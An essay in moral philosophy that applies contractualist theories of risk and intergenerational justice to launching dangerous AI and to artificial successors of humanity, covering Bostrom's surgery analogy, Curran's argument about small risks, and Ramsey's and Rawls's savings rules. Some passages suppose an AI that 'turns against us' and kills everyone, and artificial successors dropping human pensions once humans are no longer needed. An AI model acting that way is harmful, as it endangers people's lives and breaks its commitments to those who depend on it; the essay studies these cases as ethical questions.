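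Frick deals with the medical experiments by requiring that each step be justifiable when somebody takes it. When the doctors come to experiment on the person they have chosen, she faces almost certain harm. They can't justify this to her by pointing out that her odds were good before they chose her.

A similar distinction may explain our reactions to two ambulance policies that Frances Kamm compares. Under one, ambulances may speed, although this kills a pedestrian for every five patients it saves. Under the other, drivers must not brake for a pedestrian they can see if the delay would kill the five patients on board. Many people accept the first policy and reject the second, even though both save five people for each one killed. The second requires a driver to run over a particular person who could have lived.

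Frick's requirement would protect people from some forms of replacement. Suppose a law takes electricity from one person in a thousand, chosen by lot, and gives it to digital researchers whose discoveries will add decades to everyone else's life. The people chosen will die. Before the lottery, the law might improve everyone's prospects, but after it, officials couldn't justify cutting off the electricity to the people chosen. The requirement does much less to protect people from machines that might kill everyone, because once the machines are launched, there may be no further human decision to object to.

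### Victims nobody can identify

Rüger thinks the ex ante view gives too little protection to victims we can't identify. In his example, a villain has locked twenty-six hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. If he shoots at the one box made of ordinary glass, the person inside will die. If he shoots at the other twenty-five, their heavier glass will stop the bullets, but splinters will permanently disfigure the people inside and lower each person's well-being from 10 to 9.5.

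If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists will tell you to save her, because nobody else has nearly as much to lose. When the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in which, each hostage can expect a well-being of about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box, and about 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let the person in the ordinary box die.

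With fewer than twenty-one hostages, the calculation would favour saving the person who would otherwise die. Rüger objects that this lets many minor injuries outweigh a death, which contractualists wanted to avoid. A defender of the ex ante view can answer that nobody is adding up injuries, because the number of hostages matters only through its effect on each hostage's own odds. This answer doesn't change the outcome, in which one person dies so that others avoid scars.

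The ex ante view can also give too much weight to a victim we *can* identify. In another of Frick's cases, Jones will die in a mineshaft unless we rescue him, but the same money would reduce a hundred other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Frick would rescue Jones, since certain death gives him a much stronger complaint than any of the others has. But with a thousand other miners, we should expect twenty extra deaths if we rescue him. Frick concedes that the ex ante view then gives Jones too much weight, and he would also take the greater loss of life into account. Rüger replies that supporters of the ex post view could defend their theory in the same way, and that a theory loses much of its value if we set it aside whenever we dislike the result.

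Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid these problems. Suikkanen would let people object both to the harms they suffer and to the risks they live with. *The Luckless and the Doomed* defends the ex post view as viable. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes discounting complaints according to *objective* risk, which doesn't depend on what we know. If the mine already lies in one labourer's path, his objective risk may be close to 100%, even if nobody knows it is there.

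Whether a powerful machine will turn against us may also be settled before anyone switches it on. If it will, the objective view seems to give us complaints at nearly full strength, but the machine's makers may be unable to tell. They would have a strong reason to test it first, though they would still have to decide what to do if the tests were inconclusive.

### A gamble on everyone's life

Suppose you can expect to live another 40 years. Somebody could launch a new machine that will let you live another 140 years if it works, but will kill you at once if it fails. If the chance of failure is *p*, launching the machine gives you (1 − *p*) × 140 expected years, which is more than 40 as long as *p* is below about 71%.

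This figure varies from person to person. The table assumes that success adds a hundred years for everyone except the last person. The two cautious people care less about an extra year the more years they have left. One values a life by its remaining years raised to the power 0.74, and the other by the square root of those years.

| Person | Years left without the machine | Years left if it works | Highest failure chance worth accepting |
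|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 70 | 170 | 59% |
| Middle-aged person | 40 | 140 | 71% |
| Old person | 10 | 110 | 91% |
| Dying patient | 1 | 101 | 99% |
| Middle-aged and slightly cautious | 40 | 140 | 60% |
| Middle-aged and very cautious | 40 | 140 | 47% |
| Person who gains nothing | 40 | 40 | 0% |

Age and illness raise the figure because people who are about to die have less to lose. Caution lowers it, and a contractualist who bases complaints on generic reasons has to decide how much caution is reasonable. The encyclopedia suggests that contractualists can dismiss the objections of extremely risk-averse people, but even the very cautious person in the table would accept nearly an even chance of death.

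The last row could describe Ruth, if she doesn't want a longer life or won't have access to the treatment. Any added risk makes her prospects worse, so she has a complaint however small the risk. She resembles Jeb, an Amish farmer in the encyclopedia's entry who lives under a flight path. He gets no benefit from aeroplanes, and debris from one kills him. Even before the accident, he has reason to reject a principle that permits flying.

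A contractualist can reply that Jeb should consider a broader principle, which lets everyone live as they choose even if this imposes small risks on others. Jeb benefits from that freedom too. This is a good reply about aeroplanes, but not about a machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Ruth's way of life doesn't expose other people to anything like that risk, and if the machine fails, she will be dead and unable to benefit from the freedom.

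But comparing expected years doesn't protect Ruth well enough. If the launch has a 50% chance of failing, she loses twenty expected years, while Tomas, with one year left, gains more than forty-nine. If only the size of the complaints mattered, Tomas could insist on the launch. A contractualist should reply, as in the transplant case, that nobody's life would be secure if dying people could expose everyone else to an even chance of death whenever this might cure them. It is harder to say whether Ruth can reject a risk of one in a million.

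The ex post view can be far stricter. Suppose the machine kills people independently, so that each person has a 1% chance of dying and a 99% chance of gaining a century. For most people this is an excellent gamble ex ante. But among eight billion people, about eighty million will die. Survivors could object that without the machine they would lose a hundred years, more than the forty a typical victim loses. An ex post contractualist who merely counted years might therefore permit the machine. But if she gives enough priority to people who end up worse off, the victims' complaints will be stronger, because they die early, while everyone else would still have a normal lifespan without it. She would then forbid the machine even at a risk of one in a million, since about eight thousand people would die.

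### Bostrom's comparison with surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies this kind of calculation to AI far more capable than humans. He also starts with an average of forty remaining years, but he assumes that success would let everyone keep the death rate of a healthy twenty-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching the AI now rather than never increases expected lifespan as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. If success added only twenty years, the limit would be about 33%.

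Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky heart surgery. Refusing the operation isn't safe either, because the patient will die of the disease, but it may be worth waiting for a better surgeon. In his more detailed models, the best delay is often a few months or a few years. He often favours developing the system fast and then pausing briefly before releasing it, because researchers would learn a lot quickly once they could study the finished system.

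He considers only the interests of people who already exist and leaves out digital minds with moral status. He also says that his models don't by themselves support particular policies. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

A contractualist would not object to the focus on individuals who exist. Using an average isn't a serious problem here either, because a gain of this size far outweighs differences in age. Even a child with eighty years left would have a limit of about 94%. However, a heart patient can refuse surgery, whereas a single launch imposes the risk on everyone. People have reason to want a say in whether they take such a risk, even when it is a good bet.

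Contractualists have to compare launching now with waiting as well as with never launching. Suppose the chance of failure is 30% today but will be 10% in ten years, and that success adds a century to the life of anyone still alive. Asha is young and has sixty years left. She can expect 112 years if we launch today and 145 if we wait, ignoring the chance that something else kills her first. Tomas has one year left. He can expect about 71 years if we launch today, but only that one year if we wait.

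Launching today therefore deprives Asha of 33 expected years, while waiting deprives Tomas of nearly 70. Strict pairwise comparison favors launching today, even if Tomas is the only dying person and everyone else is in Asha's position. Bostrom likewise finds that the old and the sick should prefer an earlier launch, other things being equal, and that giving priority to the worse off probably shortens the best delay. But it is hard to believe that one dying man could require eight billion people to accept three times the risk. Scanlon's current view handles this case better because it requires Tomas to consider everyone else's reasons too.

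### Curran's argument about small risks

These gambles involve large chances of disaster. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, Curran asks what contractualists should do about very small chances. She argues against *longtermism*, the view that in many situations we ought to do whatever most improves the prospects of people in the far future. Longtermists often want to spend money on slightly lowering the risk of a catastrophe, because so many lives are at stake. Curran grants for the sake of argument that future people can have the same complaints as we do, and she assumes that our choices don't change how many of them there will be.

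In her case *Chancy Treatment*, a hundred million people each have a 0.005% risk of developing a fatal disease. We can either give them all a pill that removes the risk or use the money to cure Arthur, who already has the disease and will almost certainly die without treatment. The pill would save 5,000 people on average, while the treatment would save one.

On the ex ante view, which judges complaints by people's prospects before the outcome is known, Arthur has by far the strongest complaint, so we should treat him. The ex post view, which judges complaints by how things turn out, seems to favour the pill. If each person's risk is independent of everyone else's, we can be sure that thousands of people will die without the pill, and each of them will lose as much as Arthur would if untreated.

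Curran points out that catastrophes don't work this way. An asteroid either hits or misses, and an AI system either turns on humanity or doesn't. So she changes the case so that either all hundred million people get the disease or none of them do. The average number of deaths is still 5,000, but no possible outcome has 5,000 deaths.

On Curran's version of the ex post view, the less our action changes the probability of a harm, the more we reduce each complaint about it. Without the pill, there are a hundred million complaints of death, but we reduce each by 99.995%, so Arthur's complaint is again by far the strongest. Her ex post view therefore agrees with the ex ante view when everyone lives or dies together. She concludes that contractualists should give little weight to slightly lowering the risk of a catastrophe when they could help somebody like Arthur instead.

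The way a risk is spread can therefore affect how strongly an ex post contractualist objects to it. They may forbid a machine that is certain to kill eighty million people but object only weakly to one with a 1% chance of killing all eight billion, even though the average number of deaths is the same and the second machine might end humanity.

#### The volcano

Curran admits that her argument may seem to show that contractualism leads to an absurd result. Suppose a volcano has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing all ten million people in a city. The government can pay either for engineering work that would protect them or for treatment that would save Donald, a patient in a distant city. Most of us think the government may protect the city, and perhaps must. But this is another risk that everyone shares, so contractualism seems to require saving Donald.

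Curran first answers that governments should evaluate whole programmes instead of single projects. One project to protect a city from a volcano will probably never save anybody, but a national programme against floods, earthquakes and eruptions almost certainly will. On the ex post view, the people it saves can then have complaints nearly as strong as Donald's. She doubts this would work for far-future catastrophes, because each project changes the probabilities so little that we would need an impractical number of them.

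Her own volcano example is also a difficult case for this answer. If each project guarded against an independent 0.05% risk, a government would need about 6,000 projects for a 95% chance that at least one would be useful. The answer works better for common disasters.

Curran sees two further problems. First, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems worth having, but someone facing a 70% chance of death has a weaker complaint than Donald, whose death is certain. Limited aggregation could help with this problem if such complaints are close enough in strength to Donald's. Second, a useless project could be justified just because it belonged to a useful programme.

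Her second answer is that the chance of saving lives can be low for different reasons. Strong buildings reliably save people in earthquakes, so their chance of saving anyone is low only if an earthquake is unlikely. Over a longer period, an earthquake becomes more likely, and the chance that the buildings will save someone rises with it. For example, a flood with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 95% chance of happening at least once in 150 years. With catastrophes in the far future, the chance is usually low because we don't know whether our efforts will have any effect, and a longer period doesn't make them more reliable.

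This is a reasonable distinction, but it doesn't always separate cases involving volcanoes from cases involving dangerous machines. A reliable off switch would be more like a strong building than a vague attempt to improve the distant future. Both of Curran's answers also depend on the ex post view, so someone who accepts the ex ante view still has to explain why the government may protect the city.

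Curran's argument also limits what defenders of replacement can claim. On the ex post view, tiny chances of preventing enormous disasters generate only weak complaints, which she counts as an advantage of the view. The same is true of tiny chances of enormous benefits. If a dangerous experiment has a one in a million chance of producing a utopia, nobody can reject a ban on it by citing how wonderful the utopia would be for everyone in it.

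### Known victims and shared risks

Contractualism protects humans better against known sacrifice than against shared risk. Ruth can object to losing the rest of her life if somebody plans to kill her to make room for a successor. But if somebody plans to launch a machine with a 0.005% chance of killing everyone, she can object only to losing about seventeen hours of the forty years she expects to have left. The machine would kill 400,000 people on average, but none of them has a stronger ex ante complaint than anyone else in Ruth's position. If the machine is the only way to save Tomas, his complaint against not launching it is far stronger than any of their complaints against launching it.

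A weak complaint can still justify rejection when the opposing complaints are even weaker. If a company's owners could remove the risk by spending slightly more on testing, Ruth could reasonably insist on the tests. Curran's cases are harder because somebody will die if we spend the money on reducing the risk.

Ruth can also object to a principle that lets people take such risks repeatedly. If 10,000 inventors each launched a machine with an independent 0.005% chance of killing everyone, the total risk would be about 39%. Ruth faces all of these risks herself, so she can add them together, as Irene does with her lost months. She could therefore reject a principle that permits every launch with a risk this small. But if a single launch could save Tomas, and a rule reliably prevented any more, she could again object only to an expected loss of seventeen hours of life.

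## Whether later generations could demand an earlier one's sacrifice

Successors we never make can't complain, but some successors may come to exist whatever we do. Suppose a company has started an automatic factory that nobody can shut down, and it will begin making artificial people in sixty years. The company has already fixed their designs, so our choices won't affect which of them exist and the non-identity problem doesn't arise. They have the same standing as a child who is certain to be born, and they might ask us to give up a great deal so that they can live well.

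### Ramsey's savings rule

Anyone who wants the greatest total well-being over all time should expect earlier generations to have to sacrifice a lot for later ones. In *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, Ramsey (1928) worked out how much of its income a nation should save for that purpose. He refused to count an enjoyment for less merely because it comes later, and called doing so "ethically indefensible".

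Ramsey supposed that there is a highest level of enjoyment that economic growth can bring, which he called Bliss. Saving more gets us there sooner but leaves us less to enjoy on the way. If a family spends *x* and saves *s* each year, his rule is

*s* × *u*(*x*) = *B* − *U*(*x*),

where *B* is Bliss, *U*(*x*) is the family's present enjoyment, and *u*(*x*) is the extra enjoyment it would get from spending one more pound.

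John Maynard Keynes gave Frank Ramsey a simple explanation of why Ramsey's saving rule works. If a family that saves £300 a year saves £1 less, it reaches Bliss one three-hundredth of a year later. It therefore loses one three-hundredth of the difference between a year's enjoyment at Bliss and a year's enjoyment now. At the right rate of saving, this loss equals the enjoyment the pound would buy.

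In Ramsey's example, a family gets 3 units of enjoyment from spending £200 a year and 5 from spending £500, and Bliss is 8 units. A family with an income of £500 should save about £300 and live on the rest. It is then 5 units short of Bliss, and since an extra pound of spending would add about a sixtieth of a unit, the £300 it saves is also worth about 5 units. Ramsey admitted that saving three-fifths of one's income was far more than anybody would normally suggest.

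Better successors would make the rule even harsher. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* notes that Ramsey took the size of future generations as given. But he thought that population growth and inventions that raised the level of Bliss would both be reasons to save even more. Suppose the factory's people could reach 80 units instead of 8. If the family cut its spending to £150, the lowest income in Ramsey's table, the left side of the equation would be about 8 and the right side 78. The family would have to keep cutting until an extra pound was worth more than six times what it is worth at £150, and by then it might well be starving.

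Discounting future enjoyments would reduce the sacrifice demanded. Ramsey also considered a rate at which an enjoyment counts for half as much if it comes a century later and a quarter as much if it comes two centuries later. But a contractualist can't discount anyone's complaint this way, because hunger will be just as bad for somebody in two hundred years as it is today.

A member of the saving family can object that nobody enjoys the total, but this doesn't defeat the demand for her sacrifice. Saving takes each member of the family from 5 units to 3, while someone born after the community reaches Bliss has 8 instead of the 5 she would have had if nobody had saved. The later person gains 3 and each family member loses 2, so strict pairwise comparison favours the later person, even though she is much better off. Contract theorists need some other limit on what later generations can demand.

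### Rawls's just savings principle

Rawls's limit comes from the *original position*, an imaginary meeting where the parties choose principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance. In the first version, the parties all belong to the same generation, but they don't know which one, or whether their society is rich or poor. Finneron-Burns points out that Rawls's argument also treats them as the first generation that the new principle will govern. The parties can't change whether earlier generations saved, so if they cared only about themselves, they would vote to save nothing.

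To avoid this result, Rawls made the parties heads of families who care about the next generation or two. Those generations will care about the ones after them, so the concern extends indefinitely. He thought such people would choose a *just savings principle*, under which each generation adds to what it inherited until just institutions and basic liberties are secure. After that, justice requires no further net saving, though people may still save. Rawls denied that a society has to be rich to be just. He also saw that compulsory saving for the sake of growth would make the poor pay for the rich, since earlier generations are usually poorer.

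This principle doesn't require us to make sacrifices for anyone's Bliss. If we leave the factory's people a fair legal system and the means to keep it running, they can't complain that we could have made them richer.

The assumption about families is harder to defend. Finneron-Burns calls it ad hoc, because Rawls lets the parties care about their descendants but not about one another, and she reports Ernest Partridge's complaint that it is biased against people who remain childless. The assumption also gives the parties little reason to worry about what Brian Barry called "sleepers", policies that cause serious harm only after several generations. And artificial people would have no head of a family to represent them at the meeting, unless we agree with Moravec that they are our children.

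Rawls later dropped the assumption. In *Political Liberalism*, he asks the parties to choose the principle they would want earlier generations to have followed. They would choose a moderate rate of saving, because they would inherit nothing if every generation saved nothing, and could never use their large inheritance if every generation saved everything. The same reasoning counts against a principle that every generation must die to make room for a better one, since anyone who gained from it would soon have to die under it.

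### Who attends the meeting

In the revised version, some of the people at the meeting may choose a principle under which they never exist, because how much a generation saves affects who is born later. But Rawls's argument assumes that they will exist whatever they choose.

Trustees could choose on behalf of whoever comes to exist. But Finneron-Burns notes that Rawls wants the parties to choose principles they could live by themselves, and trustees won't have to live by the principles they choose. They might take risks with other people's lives that they wouldn't take with their own. If we stipulate that they would never take such risks, they start to resemble the impartial spectator whose judgement Rawls refused to rely on.

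The other way to avoid assuming that the parties exist is to include every *possible* person. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and each gives never existing a value of zero. The table shows what each could expect from four futures.

| Future | People who exist | Well-being of each | Prospect if you are sure to exist | Prospect if you might not exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few humans | 100 | 60 | 60 | 0.6 |
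| Many humans | 2,000 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Successors | 1,000 | 90 | 90 | 9 |
| Nobody | 0 | – | – | 0 |

Someone who is sure to exist looks at the average, so she prefers a few humans with good lives to many with poor ones. Someone who might not exist multiplies the average value of a life by her chance of getting one, which gives the total value divided by 10,000. She prefers the many humans, and she would go on adding people even if their lives became barely worth living. The philosopher Tim Mulgan describes this as one of two extremes that possible people might choose. The other is extinction, which very cautious parties will choose if every populated future contains at least one person whose life is worse than nothing.

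Both calculations rank the successors' future first, and neither includes the people already alive. Suppose we could reach that future only by killing fifty living humans. A possible person would have a 0.5% chance of being one of the fifty and a much larger chance of a splendid life, and would probably accept. A cautious party who was sure to exist would think about the worst position and refuse. So whether the original position protects the living depends on what we tell the parties about themselves and how cautious we make them.

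Finneron-Burns concludes that no plausible composition of the original position works. If the parties all belong to the first generation, Rawls needs an arbitrary assumption about their motives. If they are actual people from any time, their existence depends on what they choose. If they are merely possible, she doubts that we can make sense of what they want, and anything they could rationally choose leads to an absurd population. (Parfit had a similar worry about sense, since we can't suppose that in the actual history of the world we never exist.)

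Scanlon's theory avoids these difficulties because it has no veil of ignorance. Finneron-Burns observes that in Scanlon's theory we are always in effect the first generation, since we choose now for the future, and that our reason to provide for later people therefore has to be the wish to justify our conduct to them.

### What posterity can threaten

Contractarians can't appeal to that wish, and people born long after us have nothing to bargain with. Gauthier replies that the generations "do not march on and off the stage of life in a body" (quoted in Arrhenius 1999, *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations*). Each of us deals with people older and younger than ourselves, and they deal with others in turn. Arrhenius gives the example of a nephew, not yet born, who will look after your daughter in her old age only if he has £10,000 in the bank. Your daughter knows this, so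 if you don't set the money aside for him, she will save for her own care instead of paying for yours. You will then have to pay for your own care, at a cost of more than £10,000. So your nephew can in a sense punish you, even if you die before he is born.

Kevin Sauvé objected that if each generation will save only when the previous ones have saved, nobody will ever start. Heath (1997) answers him in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* with a repeated game between overlapping generations. Arrhenius presents a simplified version in which four people are alive at a time and each lives through four twenty-year rounds. Everyone who cooperates on a shared cornfield gets two units for each cooperator. A person who doesn't cooperate gets three units more than a cooperator does, so if nobody cooperates, everyone gets three.

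The oldest person always shirks, because nobody can punish her afterwards. The other three cooperate as long as all the younger people do. A person then gets 6 units in each of her first three rounds and 9 in her last, or 27 in total. If she shirks in her first round, she gets 7, cooperation collapses, and she gets 3 in each later round, or 16 in total.

Suppose the people in the first round can use a fertiliser that increases their harvest but permanently destroys the soil by the fifth. If they do, nobody will have any reason to cooperate in the fourth round, because there will be no later harvest to lose. That removes the reason to cooperate in the third, and so on back to the first. Heath concludes that every generation has an effective threat against all the earlier ones.

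Arrhenius shows that the threat is easy to get around. If the soil recovers in the sixth round, everyone does better by putting up with one barren period than by ending cooperation. A person who is in her second round when the soil fails gets 22 units over her life instead of 27, but she would get at most 14 if she stopped cooperating. The first generation can therefore take its bigger harvest even though this leaves her with less, and later generations can do the same. The first generation could also leave its successors a harvest only just big enough to make cooperation worthwhile, or damage the land so badly that they had to cooperate to survive.

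Mutual advantage lets earlier generations take too much from later ones. Mutual advantage could hardly require an earlier generation to die for a later one, because nobody has reason to join a scheme that leaves them worse off than staying out.

### Successors who look after the last humans

The last humans may live beside their artificial successors for decades, and they will need somebody to feed and nurse them. *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation* (Heath, 2025) describes how people manage this now through *indirect reciprocity*, in which the people you help needn't be the people who help you. Workers in rich countries give up about a fifth of their earnings and can then expect around eighteen years of comfortable retirement. Younger people have to produce the food that retirees eat, even if retirees feel they are living on their own savings, and the young could cheat them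 by letting inflation destroy the money.

Corvino's *Why we need future generations* explains why later generations might not be able to demand an earlier one's sacrifice. On one account, workers support today's pensioners because they expect the next generation to support them in turn. An artificial worker that never grows old has no such expectation, so it can stop paying human pensions without worrying about its own retirement. If there are no younger humans, nobody can retaliate.

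Successors might still depend on one another's promises. If they keep their savings in the same currency as humans, they can't inflate away human pensions without losing their own wealth. This would make humans partners in the scheme, but only until someone found a way to cancel human claims separately. Humans would have a much stronger position while the successors still needed them, for example to build more power stations. After that, a theory of mutual advantage faces the same problem as in any bargain between humans and machines that no longer need them.

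A contractualist would say that the pensioners can complain whether or not anyone needs them. If they paid for the power stations because the successors had promised to support them, they have planned their old age around that promise. Any successor who can understand this owes them a justification for breaking the promise.

### Enough for a decent life

Finneron-Burns begins her account of what we owe later people under contractualism by rejecting equality between generations. If we expect later people to be richer than we are, we could make them our equals by destroying resources, but this would burden them and benefit nobody. Scanlon objects to inequality mostly because of what it does to people who live together. It can humiliate the poor, give the rich control over them, or corrupt the institutions they share. None of this can happen between people whose lives never overlap.

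Humans and artificial people who are alive at the same time could differ greatly in wealth. Finneron-Burns expects neighbouring generations to differ only slightly, with large gaps building up only between distant ones. But artificial successors might be a thousand times richer than the humans living alongside them, or might start life owning nothing in a world where humans own everything. In either case, the poorer side could object to being under the richer side's control.

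She also rejects the view that bringing people up to a decent level always comes first. Suppose a decent life requires 50 units, and A has 49.9, B has 10 and C has 1,000. If the only way to give A and B a tenth of a unit each were to reduce C to 50, that view would require it, since A would reach the threshold. C could reasonably reject such a principle because she would lose 950 units to give two people almost nothing.

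In her own account, she weighs the burden on each side using three principles. The account concerns *opportunities* for well-being, since we can't stop later people from wasting what we leave them.

- *Sufficient Resources.* We must leave later people enough for a decent life, unless the burden on us would be out of proportion to their gain.
- *Additional Resources.* We must leave them more than enough if it would cost us little or nothing.
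- *Insufficient Resources.* If we can't leave them enough without losing our own decent lives, we may keep what we need. We must then leave them as well off as we can.

These principles explain what is wrong with Ramsey's demand. If 5 units are enough for a decent life, later people who will have 5 anyway can ask us for only very small sacrifices. They can't demand that an earlier family live on 3 units so that they can have 8 instead of 5.

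Even the modest second principle places some limits on what the last humans may do. Suppose they are growing old without children and want to burn the libraries and wreck the power stations so that the factory's people can't have them. The humans would lose nothing they need by leaving these things intact. Spite isn't a good enough reason for the destruction, so the artificial people could reasonably reject a principle that permits it.

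### Whether the duty could include death or childlessness

Someone who dies young loses everything that a decent life requires, so the third principle lets people refuse to die even if their successors will then be poor. Later people can't override this refusal by being more numerous, just as the digital persons couldn't use their numbers to make humans give up their own protection.

Her account has a gap, though, because for simplicity she treats each generation as a single agent and ignores differences between its members. Suppose we could provide for the factory's people by letting one human in a hundred die. A contractualist has to consider the loss to each person who would die, which is not at all moderate, even if losing one per cent might look moderate for humanity as a whole.

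A generation may still have to accept death if it could survive only by killing later people. For example, people might be able to survive a long winter only by running reactors whose waste will poison everyone alive in two hundred years. Finneron-Burns quotes Scanlon's remark that you can't always reject a principle just because it forbids something you must do to save your life. If we may not kill a patient for the organs we need to survive, we presumably may not poison our descendants either, or any artificial people who will be alive then.

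This falls well short of a duty to make room. In her example, one generation plants a bomb that will ruin the lives of people two generations later, and the generation in between finds it. They have to defuse it if the sacrifice is moderate, even though they didn't plant it. On her principles, they needn't give up their own decent lives to do so, but they would have no right to plant a bomb themselves. People who go on farming their land haven't planted a bomb, even if their successors would like the land.

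Childlessness is harder to assess, because not having children doesn't kill anyone. Contractualism can require people not to have a child whose life would be very bad, for the child's sake, but Finneron-Burns thinks parents may have good reason to reject Savulescu's principle that they should have the best child they can. Shiller's objection to human lives is only that they could be much better, which doesn't show that human children would have a complaint about being born.

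The factory's people might object to sharing the planet with humans. Suppose that sixty years from now the land will support ten billion people at 50 units each, and that the factory will produce exactly ten billion. If humans also have a billion children, and everyone shares equally, each person will have about 45 units and fall short of a decent life. Limiting couples to one child each would halve the number of children and raise the figure to nearly 48. Such a limit might be hard to reject, depending on how the authorities enforced it. A complete ban would add only about two more units per person, and Ruth would have to give up having children. Her loss is much greater than any artificial person's gain, so she could reject the ban.

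If it is still possible, resetting the factory to make nine billion people instead of ten would be much easier to justify than either restriction. The other billion would never exist, so they would have no complaint, and there would be enough for everyone else, including Ruth's children.
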